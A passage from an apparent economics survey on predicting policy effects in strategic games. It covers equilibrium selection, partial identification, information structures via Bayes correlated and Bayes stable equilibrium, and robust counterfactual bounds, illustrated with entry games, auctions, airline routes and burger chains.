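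One way to select among equilibria is to simulate how firms learn, as Robin Lee and Ariel Pakes did in a 2009 paper. The analyst starts from current play, simulates firms responding to each other under the new payoffs, and sees where they settle. Borkovsky and colleagues find this approach attractive because it bases the selection rule on assumptions about how firms behave.

Suppose the two firms in the opening example take turns choosing their best reply. Of the markets that are contested once both firms receive the subsidy, a quarter previously had room only for firm 1 and a quarter only for firm 2. Another quarter were already contested and occupied by firm 1, and the last quarter were empty. A firm already in a contested market stays, and its rival stays out. Whichever firm moves first takes the empty markets.

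Firm 1 therefore wins half to three-quarters of the contested markets and enters 61% to 64% of all markets. If it had continued to win every contested market, it would have entered 67%. So "nothing changes except the subsidy" can mean either that the same rule decides who gets contested markets or that the firms already in a market stay there.

The prediction also depends on the details of how firms learn. If both firms respond to an empty market at the same moment, both enter, lose money and leave, and the cycle starts again. Data from an old equilibrium won't show which description of learning is right, because firms in equilibrium have stopped adjusting.

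**Choosing a number within the range.** Sung Jae Jun and Joris Pinkse (2020) studied how to justify a single prediction when the model allows many. For example, the analyst might choose the number that makes the largest possible error as small as possible. If firm 1's entry rate could be anything from 5/9 to 6/9, that number is the midpoint, 61%, which is off by at most 5.6 percentage points. If predicting too high is twice as bad as predicting too low, the best choice is 59%. These numbers depend on how the analyst weighs errors as well as on the evidence, so a reader who weighs them differently needs to see the range too.

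### When old outcomes can replace the model

Canen and Song ask when an analyst can extrapolate from past outcomes without modelling payoffs or equilibria. Labour economists often do this with what are called decomposition methods, for example to predict how a higher minimum wage would change the distribution of wages. In a game, the obvious worry is that players will change their strategies when the policy changes.

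Suppose 80% of towns give entrants nothing, while the other 20% already give each entrant a tax break worth 0.5. The towns are otherwise alike. The government's subsidy of 0.5 puts firms in the first group in the same position as firms that get the tax break. Since firm 1 enters 2/3 of the towns with a tax break, the analyst predicts that it will enter 2/3 of the others once they have the subsidy.

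Let m(x) be the average outcome in old markets with observed characteristics x, and suppose the policy changes x to f(x). The predicted average outcome under the policy is the average of m(f(x)) over all markets. The analyst can estimate m by regression.

For this to equal the equilibrium prediction, the selection rule must satisfy an *invariance condition*. Let w be everything that affects payoffs in a market, including what the analyst can't see. Then:

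if the equilibrium outcomes at w are the same before and after the policy, firms choose each of them with the same probability as before.

The argument has three steps:

1. A subsidised town where the firms would earn 0.7 and 0.4 alone has the same equilibria as a tax-break town where they would earn 0.7 and 0.4 alone.
2. By the invariance condition, firms choose among those equilibria in the same way in both towns.
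3. The unobserved parts of profit have the same distribution in both groups of towns. Average outcomes are therefore the same too.

The analyst doesn't need to know how much competition reduces profits, how profits are distributed or which firm gets a contested market. Todd and Wolpin predicted the effect of a wage subsidy in a similar way, by matching workers earning $10 with workers earning $12. Here the analyst matches whole markets, so the data already include the rivals' responses.

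If the new game has a unique equilibrium at every w, the invariance condition holds automatically. The result also covers games with private information, provided the policy changes only something that all players observe and the change doesn't alter what a player infers about rivals' private information. For example, if a policy secretly lowers some firms' costs, a firm whose own costs haven't changed now faces rivals who enter more often, so its old behaviour no longer predicts what it will do.

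The third step fails if, for example, towns offer tax breaks because they struggle to attract firms. The analyst would then underestimate the effect of the subsidy. Canen and Song show that the method still works if observed characteristics account for such differences between towns.

**When the policy goes beyond the data.** The towns that already have a tax break also receive the subsidy, so their entrants get 1.0 in total. No town in the old data offers that much. Canen and Song handle this by letting the outcome in those towns be anything possible:

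L ≤ prediction ≤ L + Δ.

Here L is the contribution of markets that stay within the range of the data, and Δ is the share of markets that leave it. The towns that start with nothing contribute 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533, and Δ is 0.2, so firm 1 will enter between 53% and 73% of towns. The true figure is 69% if firm 1 still gets every contested market. Canen and Song prove that these bounds are as narrow as possible without further assumptions about payoffs outside the range.

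Canen and Song's method does not recover types, which limits what it can predict. In the earlier second-price auctions, where the reserve was always 1/2, an analyst who recovered the values above 1/2 could predict revenue exactly at a reserve of 0.75. Canen and Song's method gives almost no information about revenue at 0.75, because no past auction had that reserve. If reserves had varied for reasons unrelated to bidders' values, though, the analyst could predict revenue at 0.75 from past auctions with that reserve, without recovering any values. Canen and Song work this out for first-price auctions.

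Canen and Song also used the method to study how other airlines respond when Southwest's costs on a route fall. On average the others enter less, as expected if Southwest deters them. The effect comes mainly from small markets; in large ones, their entry hardly changes. Canen and Song also compared predictions for another policy with what airlines later did.

The method generally doesn't apply if the policy changes who can play or what they can do, which rules out mergers, new potential entrants and most changes of auction format or school assignment procedure. It suits changes in a tax, a subsidy or a reserve price, but most of the redesigns considered so far still require a model of the players.

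### Policies that change what firms expect of each other

The invariance condition may fail because a policy can change which equilibrium is *focal*, meaning the one that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. Suppose a minister presents the subsidy as support for firm 2, the local company. Both firms receive the same money, but both now expect firm 2 to take the contested markets. Firm 1 then enters 5/9 of the towns that start without a tax break, instead of the 2/3 that the analyst predicted from the tax-break towns.

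Canen and Song reply that a game's predictions consist entirely of its equilibria at each w. If those stay the same but behaviour changes, the cause must lie outside the game. They also note that economists already rely on the condition when they assume that firms will keep playing the same equilibrium or will always play the one most profitable for a given firm, or when they apply an estimated selection rule to the new game. They accept that the condition is restrictive but consider it reasonable for small policy changes, such as the 10% increase in market size that Jia considered.

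The assumption isn't safe just because other methods often need it too, and a small policy can still produce a large error. In the example, even a subsidy of 0.01 leaves a ninth of markets contested, and the minister's speech could shift all of them to firm 2.

In Canen and Song's simulations of a two-firm game, the true outcome could fall outside their bounds when they replaced a coin toss between equilibria with a rule that always favoured firm 1. This was most likely for small policies, where the bounds are narrowest. With milder changes in the rule and few contested markets, the error stayed below 3 percentage points. Knowing how many markets are contested is therefore useful, but it requires estimating payoffs, which the method was meant to avoid.

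### Reporting everything that could happen

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a selection rule can report the outcomes under all of them. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, do this with what they call the *counterfactual predictive distribution set*. It combines four sources of uncertainty:

- The new game may have several equilibria, so even a market with known payoffs has a set of possible outcomes.
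- The analyst can't observe everything that affects profits, so the set of possible outcomes varies from market to market with some probability distribution.
- The old data may fit many different payoffs, each of which gives its own distribution of these sets.
- The old data are only a sample, so the analyst is also unsure which payoffs fit.

For any event, the analyst can then report the probability that it *must* happen, meaning that it happens in every equilibrium, and the probability that it *could* happen, meaning that it happens in at least one. With the subsidy and a known loss of 1 from competition, the probability that firm 1 must enter is 5/9, and the probability that it could enter is 6/9. For the event that exactly one firm enters, both probabilities are 26/36, so the prediction is exact.

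Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the losses from competition. The old data allowed a range of losses, from 1 for both firms to 0.50 for firm 1 and 1.33 for firm 2. Ignoring sampling error, the predictions for firm 1, which entered 55.6% of markets before the subsidy, are:

| What the analyst assumes | Firm 1's entry rate with the subsidy |
|---|---|
| Both losses are 1, and the selection rule doesn't change | 66.7% |
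| Both losses are 1, and the selection rule may change | 55.6% to 66.7% |
| Any losses that fit the old data, and the selection rule doesn't change | 66.7% to 69.4% |
| Any losses that fit the old data, and the selection rule may change | 55.6% to 76.9% |

Here, uncertainty about which equilibrium will be played matters much more than uncertainty about payoffs, so better estimates of the losses would help little unless the analyst could also justify a selection rule.

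Kline and Tamer's approach covers changes that Canen and Song's excludes, such as adding players or removing actions. The analyst can also assume equilibrium in the old game but only rationality in the new one, on the grounds that firms need time to adjust.

Kline and Tamer allow players to randomise, because a game may have no equilibrium otherwise. Suppose firm A wants to enter only if B stays out, B only if C stays out, and C only if A stays out. If A enters, C stays out, so B enters, and then A wants to stay out. If A stays out, C enters, so B stays out, and then A wants to enter. A change of rules could create such a game even if the old one always had an equilibrium without randomising.

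Kline and Tamer applied their method to US airline routes in the fourth quarter of 2023, treating all low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as a second. They made predictions for fairly small markets. For the new game they used *correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate their actions through shared signals. It includes every mixture of ordinary equilibria and is easier to compute. The results were nearly identical when they ruled out randomisation.

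They considered removing each player and making entry more profitable for each. The increase equaled their highest estimate of how much more profit a firm makes in a larger market than in a smaller one, within this group. The table shows the estimated ranges for the share of markets with each outcome.

| | Nobody serves the market | Both serve it | Low-cost carriers serve it | Other airlines serve it |
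|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 16.1% | 39.4% | 43.5% | 79.9% |
| No change | 6.2% to 25.9% | 27.0% to 52.4% | 34.8% to 61.0% | 61.3% to 89.3% |
| Low-cost carriers removed | 9.3% to 34.7% | 0% | 0% | 65.3% to 90.7% |
| Other airlines removed | 23.6% to 64.0% | 0% | 36.0% to 76.4% | 0% |
| Entry more profitable for low-cost carriers | 3.0% to 17.4% | 40.0% to 71.4% | 58.1% to 84.5% | 58.7% to 88.9% |
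| Entry more profitable for other airlines | 1.4% to 12.1% | 32.8% to 57.8% | 33.3% to 60.6% | 85.9% to 98.2% |

The model gives wide ranges even when nothing changes. Kline and Tamer attribute this both to multiple equilibria and to imprecisely known payoffs. An analyst who held the selection rule fixed would predict the observed figures in that case, so the width of the ranges in the "no change" row indicates how cautious the method is.

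Some conclusions still hold despite this caution. If the other airlines left, more markets would have no service, since even the lowest predicted share, 23.6%, is above the observed 16.1%. Making entry more profitable for the other airlines would reduce the number of unserved markets. Doing the same for low-cost carriers would bring them into more markets, but the results don't show that any of those markets would otherwise be unserved.

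But overlapping ranges don't show that a policy has no effect. In the two-firm game with known losses, firm 1's entry rate is between 4/9 and 5/9 without the subsidy and between 5/9 and 6/9 with it. The two ranges meet at 5/9, yet the rate rises by exactly 1/9 if the selection rule stays the same. To find a policy's effect, an analyst should therefore calculate the range for the change itself, using the same payoffs before and after.

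Kline and Tamer also looked at how profits vary across markets, scaling them so that 1 is the highest estimate of low-cost carriers' average profit if the other airlines were gone. If nothing changes, low-cost carriers' average profit must be at least 0.5 in 17.8% of markets and could be in 48.0%. Without the other airlines, these figures are 19.8% and 60.3%. Given the payoff estimates, all these calculations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

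### Predicting without a distribution for hidden profits

These ranges still depend on the analyst's assumptions about the distribution of unobserved profits. The exact rise of 2/9 in the number of entrants also depends on assuming that each t is uniform. Jiaying Gu, Thomas Russell and Thomas Stringham found a way to drop such assumptions when players choose among a limited number of actions. Li (2026) explains in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* that they replace the unknown distribution with a finite list of probabilities, without losing any information relevant to the prediction.

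In the entry game with known losses of 1, a firm's choices depend on whether its t is above 0 and above 1 without the subsidy, and above −0.5 and above 0.5 with it. These four thresholds divide each firm's t into five intervals, which gives 25 combinations for the two firms. Any two markets in the same combination have the same possible outcomes both before and after the subsidy. The analyst therefore only needs to search over the probabilities of these 25 combinations for the values that give the highest and lowest predictions.

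The resulting range can be very wide. In the old data, 1/9 of markets had both firms and 7/9 had only one. If every market with one entrant also had a rival with t just below 1, the subsidy would bring in all those rivals, and the share with both firms would rise to 8/9. If none of the rivals was close to entering, the share would stay at 1/9. If t is uniform and independent across firms, the share is exactly 1/4. The average number of entrants per market could rise by anything from 0 to 8/9.

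Li shows how to add weaker assumptions than a full distribution. The method treats the old and new games as parts of one model:

1. For each market, the unknowns are the unobserved profits and the outcome in the new game.
2. The observed outcome must be an equilibrium of the old game, and the unknown outcome must be an equilibrium of the new one, given the same unobserved profits. Li calls such requirements *support restrictions*.
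3. The analyst adds any assumptions about averages or probabilities, such as the median of unobserved profits. These are *moment restrictions*.
4. The prediction is one more unknown. For example, it might equal the average number of entrants in the new game.
5. The analyst keeps every value of the prediction for which all of these conditions can hold together.

Suppose the analyst assumes only that the median of each firm's t is 0.5, as it is when t is uniform on [−1, 2]. With the subsidy, both firms are sure to enter only if both values of t are above 0.5. This happens in at most half of markets, so the range for the share of markets with both firms narrows from 11–89% to 11–50%.

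Kline and Tamer first find the payoffs that fit the old data and then work out the outcomes of the new game for each. Li's method does both steps at once, so the analyst doesn't have to simulate a game with several equilibria or specify the full distribution of unobserved profits. It also covers mergers and new competitors. The analyst might assume, for instance, that a merged firm inherits the better of the two firms' costs, or assume almost nothing about a new competitor's unobserved profit. If firms seem likely to stay where they are, the analyst can require the current outcome to continue wherever it is still an equilibrium.

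Predicting profits is also difficult because the analyst learns from a firm's entry into a market only that it expected at least to break even, not an upper limit on what it earned. Earlier results on sharp identified sets, including those of Beresteanu and colleagues, generally require such limits. Li proves that the same calculations remain useful without them. They may keep some values outside the identified set, but no valid statistical test on a finite sample could distinguish them from the values inside it.

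This guarantee depends on how the analyst writes the model. "The firm never enters at a loss" and "the average number of loss-making entries is zero" are logically equivalent, but the analyst has to impose the first version, market by market. If the analyst imposes only the average, the calculation can keep values that the data would otherwise rule out.

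## Predicting without assuming what players know

Most of the predictions for entry games so far assume something about what the firms know. In the two-firm game of the last two sections, each firm's t is uniform on [−1, 2], competition costs each firm 1, and both firms know both values of t. If they don't randomise, both enter 1/9 of markets. Now suppose that each firm knows only its own t. A firm that expects its rival to enter with probability p enters if its own t is above p, which happens with probability (2 − p)/3. In equilibrium this must equal p, so p is 1/2. Both firms then enter 1/4 of markets instead of 1/9, although only their information has changed.

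A full description of a player's type must include what the player knows, as well as their tastes or costs. An *information structure* describes what each player knows about the state of the world (everything uncertain that affects payoffs) and about what the others know. Formally, each player receives a private signal, such as a survey result or a rumour about a rival, and the information structure is the joint distribution of signals and states.

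Information structures are too varied to recover from ordinary data. In a two-firm entry game, the data consist of four shares, one for each combination of entry decisions. But a firm might know its rival's cost exactly, roughly or only in some markets, and the rival may or may not know this. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, point out that an analyst would need to identify, at the very least, the distribution of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, through infinitely many layers.

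An analyst could choose a small family of information structures and estimate which member fits best. Grieco (2014), in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, did this for grocery stores, using a family that included both versions of the game above, and found that stricter assumptions about information could give qualitatively misleading predictions. But the true information structure may lie outside any family the analyst picks. It is easier to allow every information structure at once, as Bergemann and colleagues do.

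### Bayes correlated equilibrium

Let θ be the state, a the list of everyone's actions, and φ(a, θ) the probability that they occur together. Then φ is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the player sometimes takes and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over all of these and all states. In words, if we collect all the occasions on which a player takes some action, the player couldn't have done better on average by taking a different action on all of them. These inequalities are called *obedience constraints*, because we can imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. The constraints hold if nobody ever wants to disobey.

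Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proved in 2016 that these are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under some information structure. The argument has two directions:

1. Suppose players are in equilibrium under some information structure. Each player's action is a best reply given their signal. Averaging over all the signals that lead to the same action preserves the inequality, so the obedience constraints hold.
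2. Suppose instead that φ satisfies the constraints. Let each player's signal be the mediator's recommendation and nothing else. Following it is then a best reply, so φ is an equilibrium outcome under that information structure.

The analyst can therefore check the constraints without describing any signals. But the approach still assumes that players understand how signals, states and rivals' actions are related, so it doesn't cover players with mistaken beliefs, such as the earlier bidder who wrongly thought there were two rivals.

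### Linking the old game to the new one

The old data contain evidence about what players know, which an analyst would ignore by applying this definition to the new game alone. To use that evidence, Bergemann and colleagues imagine the players choosing actions in both games at the same time, with the same information. A player's payoff in this *linked game* is the sum of their payoffs in the two games, so their two choices are related only through what they know.

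Let a be the actions in the old game and b the actions in the new one. The prediction then takes four steps:

1. Consider all joint distributions φ(a, b, θ) of old actions, new actions and states.
2. Keep those that match the data, meaning that φ gives the observed frequencies once we add up over whatever the analyst didn't see.
3. Of these, keep the ones that satisfy obedience in both games. Each player must be unable to gain by changing either action, given *both* of their own actions.
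4. Read off the distributions of b and θ. These are the possible outcomes of the new game.

With w for the payoffs in the new game, the obedience constraint for that game is

Σ [wᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ, θ) − wᵢ(bᵢ′, b₋ᵢ, θ)] φ(a, b, θ) ≥ 0

for every pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) and every alternative bᵢ′, where the sum runs over the states and the other players' actions in both games. The pair matters because a player's old action reflects something they knew, and they still know it in the new game.

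Every condition restricts a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and any average the analyst might want to predict, such as expected revenue, is also a weighted sum of them. The analyst can therefore use a linear program to find the highest and lowest possible values of that average. The analyst doesn't need to observe the state, but if the data contain only actions, or only winning bids, step 2 imposes fewer conditions and the range of possible values widens.

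The method also needs no equilibrium selection rule. Suppose players use one equilibrium 60% of the time and another 40%. Their play is the same as in a single equilibrium where everyone also sees a public signal indicating which of the two to play. The analyst allows every information structure, so the one with this signal is already included.

A linear program can still be too large to solve. If two bidders each have 20 possible values and 20 possible bids under each of the old and new rules, φ has 64 million entries.

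### A worker who chooses correctly three times in four

Bergemann and colleagues first apply the method to a single person, so there is no need to predict what others will do. A worker decides whether to take a job. The job is worth either 1 more or 1 less than staying at home, with equal probability, and the worker may not know which. The analyst eventually learns what the job would have been worth to each worker. Three-quarters of workers chose correctly, with 3/8 taking a good job and 3/8 avoiding a bad one. Of the rest, 1/8 of all workers took a bad job and 1/8 missed a good one. The average gain from being able to work was 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25.

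At least two information structures fit these data perfectly:

- Half informed: half of the workers know exactly what the job is worth. The others know nothing and toss a coin.
- Partly informed: every worker has a signal that is right three-quarters of the time, and follows it.

Now suppose the government lowers the value of every job by 0.25. In the first case, uninformed workers expect to lose by working and stay at home, so only the 25% who know that they have a good job still work. In the second case, a worker with a good signal expects the job to be worth 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, so half of all workers still work.

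| Change in the job's value | Half informed: share working | Half informed: average gain | Partly informed: share working | Partly informed: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 25% | 0.063 | 0% | 0 |
| −0.25 | 25% | 0.188 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.438 | 50% | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.813 | 100% | 0.750 |

The partly informed case gives the lower bound on the average gain, and the half-informed case gives the upper bound. A worker always knows at least their own old choice, and basing the new decision on that alone gives the partly informed payoff, so no worker can do worse on average. The upper bound depends on how much workers could have known, given their old choices. A quarter of those who stayed at home missed a good job, but none of them can have thought a good job more likely than a bad one, or they would have taken it. They were therefore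 best informed if half of them were sure the job was bad and the other half thought it equally likely to be good or bad. The same reasoning applies in reverse to those who worked, and combining the two groups gives the half-informed case.

When nothing changes, both bounds are 0.25. Workers can repeat their old choices, so they can't do worse than before, and if their information let them do better, they already would have. The prediction is also exact if everyone chose correctly, because workers must then know everything, or if they were right only half the time, because they must then know nothing.

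An analyst may see what a job is worth only for people who took it. This makes no difference if jobs become less attractive, since those who stayed at home will still stay there. But if every job becomes worth 0.75 more, the missing data widen the range for the average gain from 0.75–0.81 to 0.63–1.00, because the analyst no longer knows how many of the people at home had good jobs available.

### Two firms whose costs are high or low

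With two players, predictions can span a range even when nothing changes. In Bergemann and colleagues' second example, a firm that enters a market earns revenue of 3 if it is alone and 1 if its rival also enters. Entry costs each firm either 0 or 2, and the four combinations of costs are equally likely. The analyst sees costs and entry decisions, and finds that each firm enters when its cost is low and stays out when it is high.

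A low-cost firm earns at least 1 by entering, so it enters whatever it knows about its rival. A high-cost firm earns 1 if it enters alone and loses 1 if its rival also enters. In the data, high-cost firms never entered. Since half of rivals have low costs, a high-cost firm with no information about its rival's cost would expect to break even by entering. With any such information, it would sometimes have thought its rival more likely to stay out than to enter, and so would have entered. The high-cost firms therefore knew nothing about their rivals' costs.

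We learn a lot from this about the firms' information, but not enough to determine what they will do next. Suppose both firms see a coin toss. On heads, firm 1 enters even if its cost is high, and on tails, firm 2 does. When it is a high-cost firm's turn, it faces a rival half the time and has the market to itself otherwise, so it breaks even and is willing to enter. When it is the other firm's turn, that firm is sure to enter, so the high-cost firm stays out.

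| Costs | Total profit in the data | Average total profit with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 2 | 2 |
| One low, one high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both high | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all markets | 2 | 1.5 |

Average total profit could therefore be anything from 1.5 to 2 with the same payoffs and information. The firms may have seen the coin all along and ignored it. To predict exactly 2, the analyst has to assume that the firms will keep playing the same equilibrium, the kind of assumption discussed in the last section.

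The range depends on the policy. An entry fee of 0.5 makes high-cost firms strictly prefer to stay out, so the prediction is exactly 1.5. A subsidy of 0.5 gives a range of 1.83 to 2.33. With a subsidy above 1, every firm enters whatever its rival does, so the prediction is exact again.

### Fixed information or information that can change

All these predictions assume that players have the same information after the reform as before it. The analyst can relax this assumption by changing the obedience constraints. If players may learn more but don't forget anything, the constraints for the old game condition only on the old action, while those for the new game still condition on both actions. If information may change in any way, each game's constraints condition only on the action in that game, so only the distribution of states connects the two games.

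For the two firms, average total profit could lie in these ranges:

| What firms know in the new game | No change in payoffs | Subsidy of 0.5 per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what they knew before | 1.5 to 2 | 1.83 to 2.33 |
| At least what they knew before | 1.5 to 2.25 | 1.5 to 2.88 |
| Anything | 0 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 |

The figure of 2.25 arises if firms learn each other's costs, so that exactly one enters when both costs are high. The figure of 0 requires firms not to know even their own costs. Each then expects to pay 1, and both always enter and break even.

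Bergemann and colleagues consider fixed information a natural benchmark, because the analyst changes only the rules. The assumption seems most reasonable just after an unexpected reform. Over a longer period, the new rules can change what is worth knowing. A bidder who bids truthfully in second-price auctions gains nothing from finding out what rivals will bid. After a switch to first-price auctions, the same bidder could save money by knowing rivals' bids, and so has a reason to investigate.

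Some reforms change information directly. If a government starts publishing all past bids, the natural assumption is "at least what they knew before". If it stops a monopolist from setting prices according to customers' characteristics, the seller will have less information to act on, which the analyst must also allow for. The bottom row of the table is rarely sensible as it stands, because firms usually still know their own costs. Most applications that let information change at least require players to know their own payoffs.

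If the analyst has data from both games, perhaps because a few towns tried the new rules first, they can test whether players' information stayed the same. If no joint distribution satisfies obedience in the linked game and matches both data sets, either the information changed or another part of the model is wrong.

Analysts can also learn what players know from variation in payoffs. In the job example, the half-informed and partly informed cases are indistinguishable at the original pay. But if some workers had been offered 0.25 less, for reasons unrelated to what they knew about the job, 25% of them would have worked in the first case and 50% in the second. A worker takes the job if the probability they assign to its being good is high enough given the pay, so with enough different pay levels, the analyst can recover the whole distribution of these probabilities. For a single decision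 maker, this distribution is all the analyst needs to know about information to make the prediction.

### Applications to auctions and supermarkets

*Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2021) uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to learn about bidders' values, whether private or common, without assuming a shape for their distribution. A candidate distribution of values is acceptable if some Bayes correlated equilibrium has both that distribution and the observed distribution of bids. A linear program can check this condition. An earlier version of the paper illustrates the method with data from auctions of offshore oil leases.

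Obedience gives a version of the earlier bid formula that holds whatever the bidders know. Take all the occasions on which a bidder in a two-bidder first-price auction bids b. Raising the bid slightly costs more whenever the bidder was already winning, and wins extra auctions only when the rival's bid is also very close to b. If neither a small increase nor a small decrease would help, the object's average value to the bidder in those close auctions must be

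b + G(b)/g(b),

where G(b) and g(b) now describe the rival's bids on occasions when the bidder bids b. If bids are independent and uniform on [0, 1/2], an object is worth 0.60 on average to someone who bids 0.30 against a rival who also bids 0.30. But this doesn't mean that everyone who bids 0.30 has a value of 0.60. Predicting a new auction may also depend on how values vary around that average, and on how much bidders know about the variation.

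Syrgkanis and colleagues predict what would happen if a seller changed the auction format, allowing information to change in any way between formats. Bergemann and colleagues suspect that the same approach could work when information stays the same.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2023), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, study how large malls affect local supermarkets in Italy. They assume that each supermarket chain knows its own payoffs, but they don't restrict what it knows about its rivals' payoffs. Their estimates and predictions differ from those they get under stricter assumptions, so assumptions about information affect conclusions about real markets too. In their main predictions, the chains' information can change once the policy takes effect. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Magnolfi and Roncoroni later added predictions that hold information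 fixed, which substantially narrowed the range of predicted outcomes.

### Burger restaurants, and bounds too wide to use

Bounds that an analyst can calculate may still be too wide to guide a decision. In *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, Koh (2023) studied where McDonald's and Burger King had restaurants in 2010, across about 55,000 urban US census tracts. Koh wanted to predict what would happen in 185 poor tracts in Mississippi if their residents had a supermarket nearby.

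Koh used Bayes correlated equilibrium and assumed only that McDonald's knows the unobserved part of its own profit. Under these assumptions, Burger King's probability of being in one of these tracts could be anything from 0 to 1, both before and after the change. The range for McDonald's was 0 to 0.71 before and 0 to 0.67 after. Koh couldn't even tell whether the two chains prefer tracts with or without supermarkets nearby.

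Koh's proposed remedy is to use the fact that restaurants can see each other. If McDonald's had a restaurant in a tract, the probability that it still had one three years later was 95%, and for Burger King it was 92%. Koh therefore assumes that each chain is content with its decision after seeing what the other has done. A *Bayes stable equilibrium* is an outcome that satisfies this stronger requirement. The obedience constraints are the same as before, except that they must hold separately for each combination of the rivals' actions, instead of on average over all of them:

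Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ 0 for every a₋ᵢ,

where the sum now runs only over states. (If the analyst assumes that players have certain signals, the constraints must also hold for each signal.)

In the example with high and low costs, both firms stay out when both have high costs. Each would regret this on seeing that its rival had stayed out, because it could enter and earn 1. The outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, but this regret means it isn't a Bayes stable one. When firms know their own profits, the stable outcomes are the same as the pure-strategy equilibria of the game with complete information. This is because a firm that can see whether its rival is in the market doesn't need to know the rival's costs to decide whether to enter.

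How much Koh could learn depended on what the firms were assumed to know at a minimum:

- If they might know nothing, the estimates were too imprecise to determine even whether the chains hurt each other's profits.
- If each chain knew the unobserved part of its own profit, no payoffs in the model fitted the data.
- If McDonald's knew this about its own profit and Burger King might know nothing, the estimates were informative. Each chain reduced the other's profit, and both preferred tracts without supermarkets nearby.

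Koh defends the last assumption by citing reports that competitors follow McDonald's because its market research is better. This is plausible, but the second assumption could also have failed because the model of profits is wrong.

With the last assumption, the predictions for the Mississippi tracts were:

| | Observed | Bayes stable equilibrium, before | Bayes stable equilibrium, after | Bayes correlated equilibrium, after |
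|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of the two chains present | 0.47 | 0.28 to 1.01 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.03 to 1.17 |
| Probability that McDonald's is present | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Probability that Burger King is present | 0.17 | 0 to 0.84 | 0 to 0.72 | 0 to 1 |
| Probability that neither is present | 0.64 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.97 |

McDonald's would be present in at most 23% of the tracts, compared with 30% in the data, so Koh predicts a fall of at least 7 percentage points. This is the only row in which the new range excludes the observed figure. The evidence for a fall isn't overwhelming, because the observed 30% comes from only 185 tracts and has a standard error of about 3 points. The ranges are conservative, since Koh lets both information and the selection rule change after the policy.

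The tighter bounds rely on the assumption that chains could change their decisions cheaply. A restaurant may stay open for years because closing it is expensive, even if its owner regrets opening it. Koh's assumption also suits fast-food restaurants better than sealed-bid auctions, where bidders can't revise their bids after seeing the others.

### Testing what players know

Bounds also become narrower if the analyst can justify assuming that players know more. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (Han, Kaido and Magnolfi, 2024) tests whether players know at least a specified minimum. The set of all outcome frequencies that could arise if players had that minimum, and possibly more, is calculated first. The test rejects the assumption if the observed frequencies are further from this set than sampling error can explain.

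The January 2026 version of the study applied the test to 1,810 US airline routes from early 2019, each with a major airline's hub at one or both ends. An airline might know more about the routes from its hub than its competitors do. The study therefore tested the assumption that the hub airline knows the unobserved part of everyone's profit, while each of the others knows at least its own. Among 16 types of route, the test rejected the assumption for 2 with a strict correction for running many tests, or 7 with a less strict one. All the rejections were for routes between large markets or routes where the hub airline had a strong presence.

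Han and colleagues conclude that analysts predicting entry should be cautious about assuming that hub airlines have superior information. The data reject this assumption but don't show which part of it failed. Hub airlines may not know their rivals' profits, or the smaller airlines may be unsure of their own. The result also doesn't show that the assumption is true for the other types of route, since the bounds there may be wide enough to include almost any pattern of entry. An analyst who assumes that hub airlines are well informed on those routes will get a narrower prediction, but much of the extra precision will come from the assumption.

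## Bounds under small departures from every assumption

The methods in the last two sections let the analyst drop assumptions about equilibrium selection and information. But they still assume that players choose the best action given what they know, and that the analyst has specified their payoffs exactly. In the two-bidder first-price auction, a bidder who values the object at 0.70 loses only 0.005 on average by bidding 0.30 instead of 0.35. Few people would notice a loss that small, yet an analyst who infers the value by doubling the bid will get 0.60 instead of 0.70.

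Peysakhovich and colleagues developed robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction to find out how much such errors could matter. The analyst considers every combination of types and new actions that is nearly consistent with optimal play in both games, and reports the best and worst outcomes among them.

### The revelation game

For each recorded action d, the analyst proposes a type t for the player who took it and an action b for that player in the new game. Two regrets show how plausible the proposal is:

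- The regret in the old game is how much more type t could have earned with the best available action than with d, given everyone else's recorded actions.
- The regret in the new game is how much more type t could earn with the best available action than with b, given the new actions proposed for everyone else.

The *loss* is the larger of the two. For example, suppose the recorded bid is 0.30, the new game is a second-price auction without a reserve, and the new bids proposed for others are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

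| Proposed value | Proposed new bid | Regret in the old game | Regret in the new game | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The *revelation game* has one imaginary player for each recorded action, who chooses t and b to make the loss as small as possible. Nobody actually plays this game, but solving it is equivalent to making a prediction. Under the standard assumptions it has exactly one equilibrium:

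1. Each imaginary player can get a loss of zero by choosing the true type, for which d was a best reply, and that type's best reply in the new game. So every loss is zero in equilibrium.
2. If nobody has any regret in the old game, the proposed types and recorded actions form an equilibrium of that game. By the identification assumption, only the true type distribution can do this.
3. If nobody has any regret in the new game, the new actions form an equilibrium for those types. By the uniqueness assumption, there is only one.

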